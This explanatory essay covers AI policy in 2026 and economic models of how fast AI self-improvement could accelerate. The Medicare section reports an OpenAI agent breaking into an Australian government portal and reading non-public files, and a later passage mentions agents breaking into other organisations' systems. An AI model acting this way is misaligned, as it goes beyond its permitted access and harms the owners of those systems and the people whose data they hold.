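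A week later, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counts 1,324. SmarterX lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg among the signers.

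The new letter asked a government to help make a slowdown possible in case the world ever needed one, a much smaller request than the 2023 letter's call for laboratories to stop at once. This probably helped the new letter attract people who disagreed about when a slowdown should begin. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the need would arise "at some point in the future".

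Within seven weeks, Amodei went from wanting the means to slow AI development to wanting to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He knew more about the technology than almost any legislator and had worried about its risks for years. If even he changed his position so quickly, a legislature would find it very hard to time its own response.

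### The Medicare breach

News of an AI incident can take months to reach a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September and announced it later that month.

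Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the Medicare breach (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. Emails and text messages also reveal delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

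The breach was in many ways the kind of warning shot that the hopeful forecast relies on. A weaker system caused it, Albanese considered its direct effects minor, the responsible company was known, and a national leader took it seriously enough to raise it at the United Nations. But the government did not learn of it for nine to sixteen weeks, so it could not respond for most of the summer. When OpenAI disclosed the other break-ins on 21 July, Australian officials still did not know about this one.

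By November, the government was planning tougher rules, according to another Information Age article, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It took about two months to start preparing a policy after learning of the breach, which is quick for a government. It had been unaware of the breach for a similar length of time.

### The argument in Washington

Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman and Musk responded favourably, but President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he considered safety the developers'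 responsibility. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic had helped set off the new push for reform, and Sacks suggested that it had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Over the autumn, Trump came to accept that the risks of AI needed managing, but he did not accept binding rules as the way to do it. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later, he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November, he said that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that the United States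 opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such rules might include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the overall pace. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

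Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to keep out competitors. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion. Audits and resident evaluators fit that description, because a large company can afford them more easily than a new one. The waiting period fits it less well, since it would hold back the companies with the strongest models. A better reason than Sacks's for the White House to object is that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the leaders' advantage if foreign developers did not have to wait too.

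The media scholar Dave Karpf objected to the September essay for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection because a law would also bind Anthropic, but the law's outline would still come from the head of a company it regulates.

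Members of Congress have written their own bills. The newsletter Transformer compares three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and none of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
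- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Voters do not seem to be holding Congress back. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said too much. In the Rutgers survey, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted strict regulation. But people may care more about other issues when they vote, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

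### How the delays compare with the pace of AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, it would release about eight more versions during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month starting period.

Capability is a better measure than the number of versions. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow during three delays. The middle column uses Mozilla's estimate for closed models, and the others show a slower and a faster pace. The last row assumes that Congress takes a year to pass a law that takes effect 18 months later.

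| Delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, about as long as Australia waited for news of the breach | 1.2 times as long | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 18 months, for most of the SAFE AI Act to start | 2.8 times | 10 times | 64 times |
| 30 months, including a year to pass the law | 5.7 times | 44 times | 1,024 times |

If capability doubled once a year, a law written for today's systems might still suit the systems in use when it took effect. At the current pace, legislators have to write rules for systems far beyond any they have seen, which is the problem Amodei described. They can cope with this better by giving a regulator general powers and letting it update the tests. All three bills do some of this by creating a regulator, but it has to be set up before it can use its powers.

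Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is meant to let people find problems before a new model helps build its successor. If a company took as long to report an incident as OpenAI took to tell Australia, the wait could end before the affected government knew about the incident. Companies would therefore need a reporting deadline much shorter than the wait.

One can still reasonably argue that institutions are adapting. In the three years after the pause letter, the warnings produced little that could slow a leading laboratory. But between April and December 2026, the White House began to act as a gatekeeper, Trump set up a task force, and Congress received three serious proposals. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, and he credits the administration with moving to set up an incident hotline with China.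 Anthropic announced employee-like access for outside evaluators about a month after Amodei proposed it, and OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later.

Public concern alone cannot explain this change, because Pew measured it at 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026. In the Rutgers surveys, however, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent in under two years. Officials acted most visibly after Anthropic showed what Mythos could do and after agents broke into other organisations' systems. This supports the hopeful forecast's basic mechanism, in which people see limited harms and respond before larger ones. It also counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that institutions that ignore a distant danger will mishandle a nearer one, but not decisively, because they have not yet shown they can handle it well.

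Almost all of these responses are voluntary or depend on the current president. Companies agreed within weeks to admit evaluators because they didn't need anyone's permission, and unless a law requires that access, they could withdraw it just as quickly.

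## 2023 to 2026: models of how long the gradual phase lasts

A law that takes two and a half years to pass and come into force helps only if the gradual phase lasts at least that much longer. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to calculate how long it will last, using equations economists developed to study growth. In their models, AI could do a lot of useful work before any runaway improvement. The length of this period is much less certain, with plausible estimates ranging from a few months to more than twenty years.

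### From 20 to 100 percent of tasks

Tom Davidson built one of these models for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or does with their brain, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. He weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020.

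AI can "readily automate" a task if companies could profitably hand it over within a year of making this a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Companies need not have handed it over yet. Davidson's choice of 20 percent as the starting point was fairly arbitrary. He thought 5 percent was too low because a single success such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50 percent too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. AI that could readily automate 20 percent of tasks could add about 10 trillion dollars a year to a world economy of about 100 trillion. Davidson's measure is closer to the gradual phase than Bostrom's because it covers the years before human-level AI, which is where Bostrom's begins.

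The calculation divides a distance by a speed. Davidson measured both in "effective compute", which for the largest training run is:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

If better algorithms halve the computation that training needs, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more leaps of that size might be enough, which gives a factor of about 100,000. A comparison with human brains gives a much smaller factor. People with 10 percent larger brains score about five IQ points higher, and if this relationship held far beyond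 the data, a hundredfold increase might be enough. But that comparison assumes intelligence is a single scale, and AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Such AI might take over a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest.

Davidson estimated the speed from how fast spending would grow and chips and algorithms would improve, and then how much AI would add to that progress by helping with the research.

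| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Full model, with people doing all the research | 12 |
| Full model, with AI helping | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

The simulations gave a shorter time than the best-guess run partly because Davidson discarded combinations of assumptions in which AI could already have automated a noticeable share of the economy in 2023. Discarding them ruled out some of the widest gaps. The simulations also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

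After adjusting for things the model left out, Davidson kept three years as his median. He gave a 10 percent chance to less than four months and a 10 percent chance to more than twenty years. He expected AI far beyond human ability less than a year after AI could do everything. If Congress began work on a law at the 20 percent mark and needed thirty months, then under the median forecast the law would be in force for about six months before AI could do everything.

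### Large effects before full automation

In Davidson's model, AI changes the world well before it can do every task, because automating some tasks frees people to concentrate on the others. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half and get twice as much of it done. Total output then doubles, as long as AI also at least doubles the work done on its half. Companies can soon run many more AIs than there were workers, which raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain.

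If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's best guess about how much the unautomated tasks hold back the automated ones. He had only weakly relevant economic evidence for that guess.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
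| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

The same arithmetic applies to research. A January 2023 post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimates that AI able to automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks would have automated 20 to 40 percent of AI research, making that research only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In the table, going from 75 to 90 percent automation multiplies output by more than going from zero to 50 percent does, so the automated share of research can grow steadily while most of the acceleration comes late.

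The simulations also show how fast the economy and AI software would grow as full automation approached. These are median figures:

| Years before AI could automate every cognitive task | World output doubles every | Quality of AI algorithms doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.2 years |

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* compares the time each doubling of world output takes with the time the next one takes, and counts a takeoff as fast if one doubling takes at least four times as long as the one after it. Davidson expected a couple of these ratios to be 3 or 4, which looks like the world Christiano described, though close to the boundary of Christiano's definition. Davidson also gave a chance of more than 20 percent to a ratio above 8.

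The output figures are probably too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. In the January post, Davidson expected capability to go from 20 to 100 percent in about three years, but thought companies would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of economic tasks to using it for more than 95 percent. This assumed that the AI reliably did what people wanted.

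He also gave a 15 percent chance that AI would add less than 3 trillion dollars a year to the world economy before some AI could disempower humanity. This could happen if a company used its best systems for research instead of selling them. People would then have experienced only AI that did about 6 percent of cognitive work. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about 100 billion dollars a year in July 2026, a thirtieth of that 3 trillion. AI is worth more to customers than they pay for it, and it could readily do more than it is now used for, so this revenue doesn't show how close AI is to the 20 percent mark.

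A longer gradual phase would give AI more time to help with AI research. In Davidson's model, a wider gap in difficulty between partial and full automation therefore makes full automation come sooner, if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed.

### A growth equation with a slow beginning

A much simpler equation is useful for seeing why a runaway process can start slowly. Let A be the capability of AI, measured on some numerical scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

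dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k is a constant and r is the returns exponent, which measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is more than 1, the doublings get shorter and, as in Solomonoff's equations, A becomes infinite at a definite date.

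Raising A from 2 to 4 requires twice as much improvement as raising it from 1 to 2, but A is twice as large at each corresponding point, so improvement is 2ʳ times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2ʳ, or 2^(1 − r), times as long as the first.

Suppose r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 0.707 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. After these three doublings, which take about 26 months, AI is eight times as capable as at the start. All the doublings together take 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. AI is about a thousand times as capable as at the start when less than six weeks of the 41 months remain.

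| Returns exponent (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for the first three doublings | Months for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 53 | No limit |
| 1 | Equally long | 36 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 32 | 93 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 26 | 41 |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 21 | 24 |

An explosive curve can therefore include two or three years in which AI improves at a pace people can follow. Good measurements would give some warning, because when r is 1.5 the second doubling takes three and a half months less than the first. But by the time the second doubling ends, more than 20 months have passed and fewer than 21 remain. A legislature that needed thirty months to act would finish too late, even if it started at the first clear sign of acceleration.

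### Estimates of r

To estimate r, economists start from two reasons why research has diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. Ord shows how the two combine in a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

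r = 1 + λ − β

This holds if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers and A measures how efficiently AI uses them. Doubling the efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β.

Past data give the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values, so they are consistent with gradual phases of very different lengths. In this model, when research effort grows steadily, software improves λ/β times as fast as the effort grows. Davidson estimated in 2023 that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings in software quality. A ratio above 1 means that r is also above 1. But if λ is 1, then β is 0.8 and r is 1.2, while if λ is 0.5, then β is 0.4 and r is only 1.1. With a first doubling of 12 months, all the doublings would take almost eight years in the first case and about fifteen in the second.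 Davidson called his estimate of research spending shaky and described massive uncertainty about how fast software had improved, so the true ratio could also be below 1.

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could cause an explosion through software alone, without more or better chips. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, calculates the size and speed from four quantities: how much automation speeds up software progress at first, the returns to research, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much less productive research becomes when more of it happens at once. Even if r is high enough for an explosion, the limits on software could keep it small. If software could improve only eightfold in the example above, the process would end after 26 months, before its fastest part.

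*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) widened the question to the rest of the economy. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Because AI already does all software research in the simulation, the six years are not a forecast of how long weak AI will last.

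*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes much faster progress. A fictional company's AI agents take over its programming in 2027 and then its research, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. At first the company keeps its strongest models for its own use, so publicly available AI lags behind what the company has. By the end of 2025 the authors had built a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier one. That shift, made within nine months, is as long as Davidson's median takeoff. It lengthens the time before AI takes over the research, without necessarily slowing what happens afterwards.

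### Scarce computers and slow experiments

The most common reason to expect a slower loop is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a millionfold but the stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would get a millionth of the computing power. Davidson included such limits in his model. He guessed that if AI automated every cognitive task and companies could run unlimited copies but had no additional machines, world output would rise only about sixfold and research on computer hardware would speed up about a hundredfold. He called both figures wild guesses.

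Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual models miss a further limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing new. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. The standard equations allow for some duplication, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible because engineers have to try an improvement before they can build on it, so no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

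Trammell sees two such limits in AI research. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so if an advance needs four three-month training runs in a row, it takes a year regardless of how many AIs work on it. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, and learn from one another's results. Better tools can raise both limits, but developing those tools is itself research. Three outcomes are possible:

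- If the ability to use many researchers at once grows at least as fast as the research effort, the usual models still hold.
- If it grows more slowly than that, but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

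This weakens the evidence from history. Trammell thinks past progress has usually depended on the number of researchers, so past data reveal little about what happens when researchers are plentiful and coordination is scarce. A ratio above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion on fixed inputs, though a ratio below 1 would still rule one out.

Trammell gives several good replies to the bottleneck argument. AI may become better at choosing experiments, so that it needs fewer. The newer *AI 2027* model includes this ability as "research taste". Copies of an AI can share code and results without years of training, and they won't leave to start a rival company. They could eventually think in more varied ways than a human team, although today's copies tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one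 Einstein and one Bohr. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks also did not prevent explosive growth if the share of tasks that AI can do rises fast enough.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion, and says hardly anyone has studied the key number. One could measure it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, with a fixed period to work on it, and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

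Even a strict bottleneck might not slow research enough for governments to respond. If it limited the speed-up to eightfold, three years of research would still fit into four and a half months. The bottleneck would also take effect mainly once AI researchers were plentiful, so scarce chips could give people longer to respond to very powerful systems but would do less to extend the earlier years in which AI is weak.

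### Ord and the length of each turn

Ord asks whether growth could approach infinity at a definite date. On a graph, such growth approaches a vertical line called an asymptote. Like Solomonoff, most researchers who use these equations expect them to fail before that date, but whether the curve heads towards an asymptote still affects how abrupt the last part of the growth is.

Ord first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. The simple equation with the exponent r doesn't include this case, because it gives exponential growth at r = 1 and growth to infinity in finite time at any higher r. If A instead grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), its logarithm grows exponentially. Capability might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million in equal periods, but it stays finite at every date.

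His more important point is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small advance immediately helped to produce the next. Real systems improve in steps. A developer trains a model, uses it for research and then trains its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite gain, however large, so capability cannot become infinite by a definite date.

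An asymptote requires the turns to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If the first takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Capability then becomes infinite within those two years, even if every turn adds the same amount.

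The earlier example where r is 1.5 shows the difference. In the third column of this table, each turn takes three months, and AI improves throughout at the rate set by its capability at the start of the turn.

| Month | Capability with continuous improvement | Capability with three-month turns | Increase during the latest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2-fold |
| 24 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.3-fold |
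| 36 | 68 | 15 | 1.5-fold |
| 48 | Infinite since month 41 | 177 | 2.3-fold |
| 54 | Infinite since month 41 | 2,279 | 4.4-fold |

The three-month turns remove the asymptote and give people several more months, but capability still rises more than 150-fold between months 36 and 54. Ord doesn't find the absence of an asymptote reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

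Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and the main stage of model training takes months. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but such improvements probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Ord therefore considers a four-stage course plausible. Progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI shortens generation times. Once these can't get much shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it levels off when AI reaches some limit. In this account the gradual phase ends during the second stage, when growth rates are rising but are still far below their peak.

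The last column of the table illustrates Ord's warning that larger jumps between releases would leave society no intermediate systems to learn from. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and capability doubles every six. Each model is then about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If research becomes ten times as fast but releases stay three months apart, each model is 32 times as capable as the last. Suppose also that a system ten times as capable as today's would cause an alarming but limited accident. At the old pace, the company would release models just below and just above that level, but at the new pace it would go from a model far below that level to one more than three times as capable as the system that would cause the accident.

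The company could avoid such jumps only by releasing models more often, because faster progress has to bring larger jumps, shorter intervals between releases, or both. Ord mentions monthly limits on how much capability can increase and compulsory pauses at chosen levels as possible restrictions. Pauses would preserve the intermediate systems and the time to learn from them, if people outside the company could use or at least examine those systems.

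Ord also doubts that anyone could identify an explosion from measurements over a short period. Growth that rose from 10 percent a month to 20 and then 30 would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the total would never become infinite in a finite time. Whether a process does reach that point depends on its whole future course, and small differences near the boundary between the two cases are hard to measure. The choice of scale can also mislead, because the length of tasks that AI can complete could become infinite just because AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence.

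### What decides the length

Davidson varied the assumptions one at a time and found that the length of takeoff depended most on the computing power needed to train AI that can do every task. The gap between that requirement and the one for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks mattered next most, followed by how well research can run in parallel and how much software improves with more research. His main simulations used a distribution of training requirements with a median of about 10³⁶ calculations using 2020 algorithms. When he lowered that median to about 10³¹, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Lower requirements shorten takeoff because the gap cannot exceed the total increase in computing power still needed, and because companies that have used only a small share of the world's chips for training can cross much of the gap by using a larger share.

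The estimated length also depends on the starting milestone. Davidson's median was three years when he counted from AI that could automate 20 percent of the whole economy's tasks, but five years when he counted from AI that could automate 20 percent of AI research to AI that could automate all of it. The second count starts earlier because AI research may be easier to automate and so would reach 20 percent before the wider economy. The earlier starting point is probably more useful for estimating how long people have to prepare, since AI would already be speeding up its own development by then.

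These are all estimates of AI capabilities, which the public may learn about much later. The *Takeoff speeds report* warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. Davidson wanted to know the speed of takeoff partly because it affects how many warning shots people get and how long safety researchers can work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do catastrophic harm. The number of years alone doesn't determine either. Outsiders could learn less from a three-year takeoff inside a company that publishes little than from an eighteen-month takeoff in which every model is public.

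The models' inputs are also much less solid than the equations make them look. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The reader worried that formal presentation would make rough guesses look like evidence. A model built on guesses can still show which assumptions matter most, as Davidson's tests do, but running thousands of simulations does not make the guesses more accurate.

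Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated the most influential models, and recommend the kind of hostile testing that climate and economic models receive. They also suggest that governments revise any plans that assume they have a long time if AI systems come to do more than half of AI research. They think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They want laboratories to measure this in a standard way, because outsiders would otherwise have to infer it from indirect evidence.

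## 2025 to 2026: AI begins to speed up AI research

Machine learning had helped with small parts of AI research for years without causing alarm. Ord mentions a 2016 system that found better ways to train neural networks and a 2022 system that designed a faster method of multiplying matrices. The gradual phase lasts as long as such help is too weak to sustain an accelerating feedback loop. By late 2026, AI was doing much more of the work, and researchers disagreed about whether it had become the main reason for faster progress at the leading companies.

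### Programmers and task lengths

In METR's trial from early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. The trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, but METR (2026) cautioned in July that it is hard to infer research productivity from the amount of code. It cited two self-reported estimates of the productivity gain, about fourfold from Anthropic and about twofold from METR's own work, both with strong warnings. In May, METR had reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

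Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A simple calculation of this kind treats research as a product of coding and other work. If coding makes up a third of the job and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

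METR's best-known measure is based on timed tasks rather than opinions of the tools. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed experts on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, episode *47* of the podcast AXRP gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is the person's time, and the model might finish such a task much faster or fail at it.

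METR originally estimated that this task length doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks pose a practical problem because an expert may have to spend a week on one to establish that it takes a week.

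Tasks inside companies are messier than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that capability scores predicted task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's, at an 80 percent success rate. If real work followed METR's trend with a doubling time of three and a half months, a 33-fold gap would put it about eighteen months behind. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to read METR's figures as the length of job that a company can safely hand over to AI.

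### OpenAI's count of research tasks

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed tasks that its researchers gave them. In October, working without help, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

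These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not measure the share of all research that AI could do. The mix of delegated tasks also changes, so the success rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks to avoid delegating.

OpenAI's earlier figures, published in September, had another weakness because their charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. If agents attempt 100 tasks and 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50 percent, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. People had also stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours.

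Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had more computing power, so the agents may not be the only cause. Researchers evidently find the agents worth using, since by November the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000 worth.

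### Why finishing tasks is not the same as faster progress

A researcher whose agents complete 46 percent of tasks still has to do the other 54 percent. If all tasks are equally long and delegation takes no effort, the researcher finishes everything in 54 percent of the time, or 1.85 times as fast. But describing each task and checking the result also takes time. The last column of this table assumes that it takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, and that the researcher redoes every failed task from the beginning.

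| Task | Agents' success rate | Speed-up with effortless delegation | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 1.30 times | 1.03 times |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 1.85 times | 1.35 times |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 1.33 times | 1.05 times |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 4.76 times | 2.44 times |

Under these assumptions, the agents saved almost no time in March and a useful amount in October. The example leaves out some benefits, such as agents working overnight or trying ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It also leaves out the wait for experiments, which can delay research however quickly people write the code.

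Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from overall progress to how much AI must be helping individual researchers. The starting point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

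1. Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used for training. If both used to contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computers. If these matter equally and the number of computers doesn't change, progress grows with the square root of the work. Two to three times the progress therefore takes four to nine times the work.
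3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed keeps rising. Cotra guesses that it has reached about ten times the old level.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from internal models. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR's 2025 trial is a reason not to put much weight on the staff's report. If the calculation is roughly right, AI can make researchers ten times as productive while capabilities improve only twice as fast.

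Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power.

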